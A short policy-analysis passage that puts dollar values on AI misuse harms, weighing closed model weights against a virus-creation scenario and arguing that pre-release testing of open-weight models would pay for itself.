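For more capable models, putting a dollar value on misuse harms could change the decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of AI that helps non-experts make a virus, closed weights and the other safeguards together would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year worldwide, valued at $12.1 billion. If closing the weights accounted for half of that benefit, it would be worth about $6 billion a year, more than the illustrative annual cost of $5 billion. If an agency counted only American deaths, closing the weights would be worth about $250 million a year, and the restriction would be justified only if it cost less than that.

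Putting a money value on harms would have been most useful for the 2026 testing program, because tests cost much less than bans. Suppose testing an open-weight model costs $5 million, the test has a 1 percent chance of revealing a serious danger, and half of developers would respond by holding the model back. The test would pay for itself if holding back a dangerous model prevented $1 billion of harm (0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $5 million). The WannaCry worm alone cost an estimated $1 billion or so. To defend the exemption, an official would have to argue that the chance of finding a danger is much lower, that developers would ignore the result, or that attackers would get an equally capable model elsewhere.
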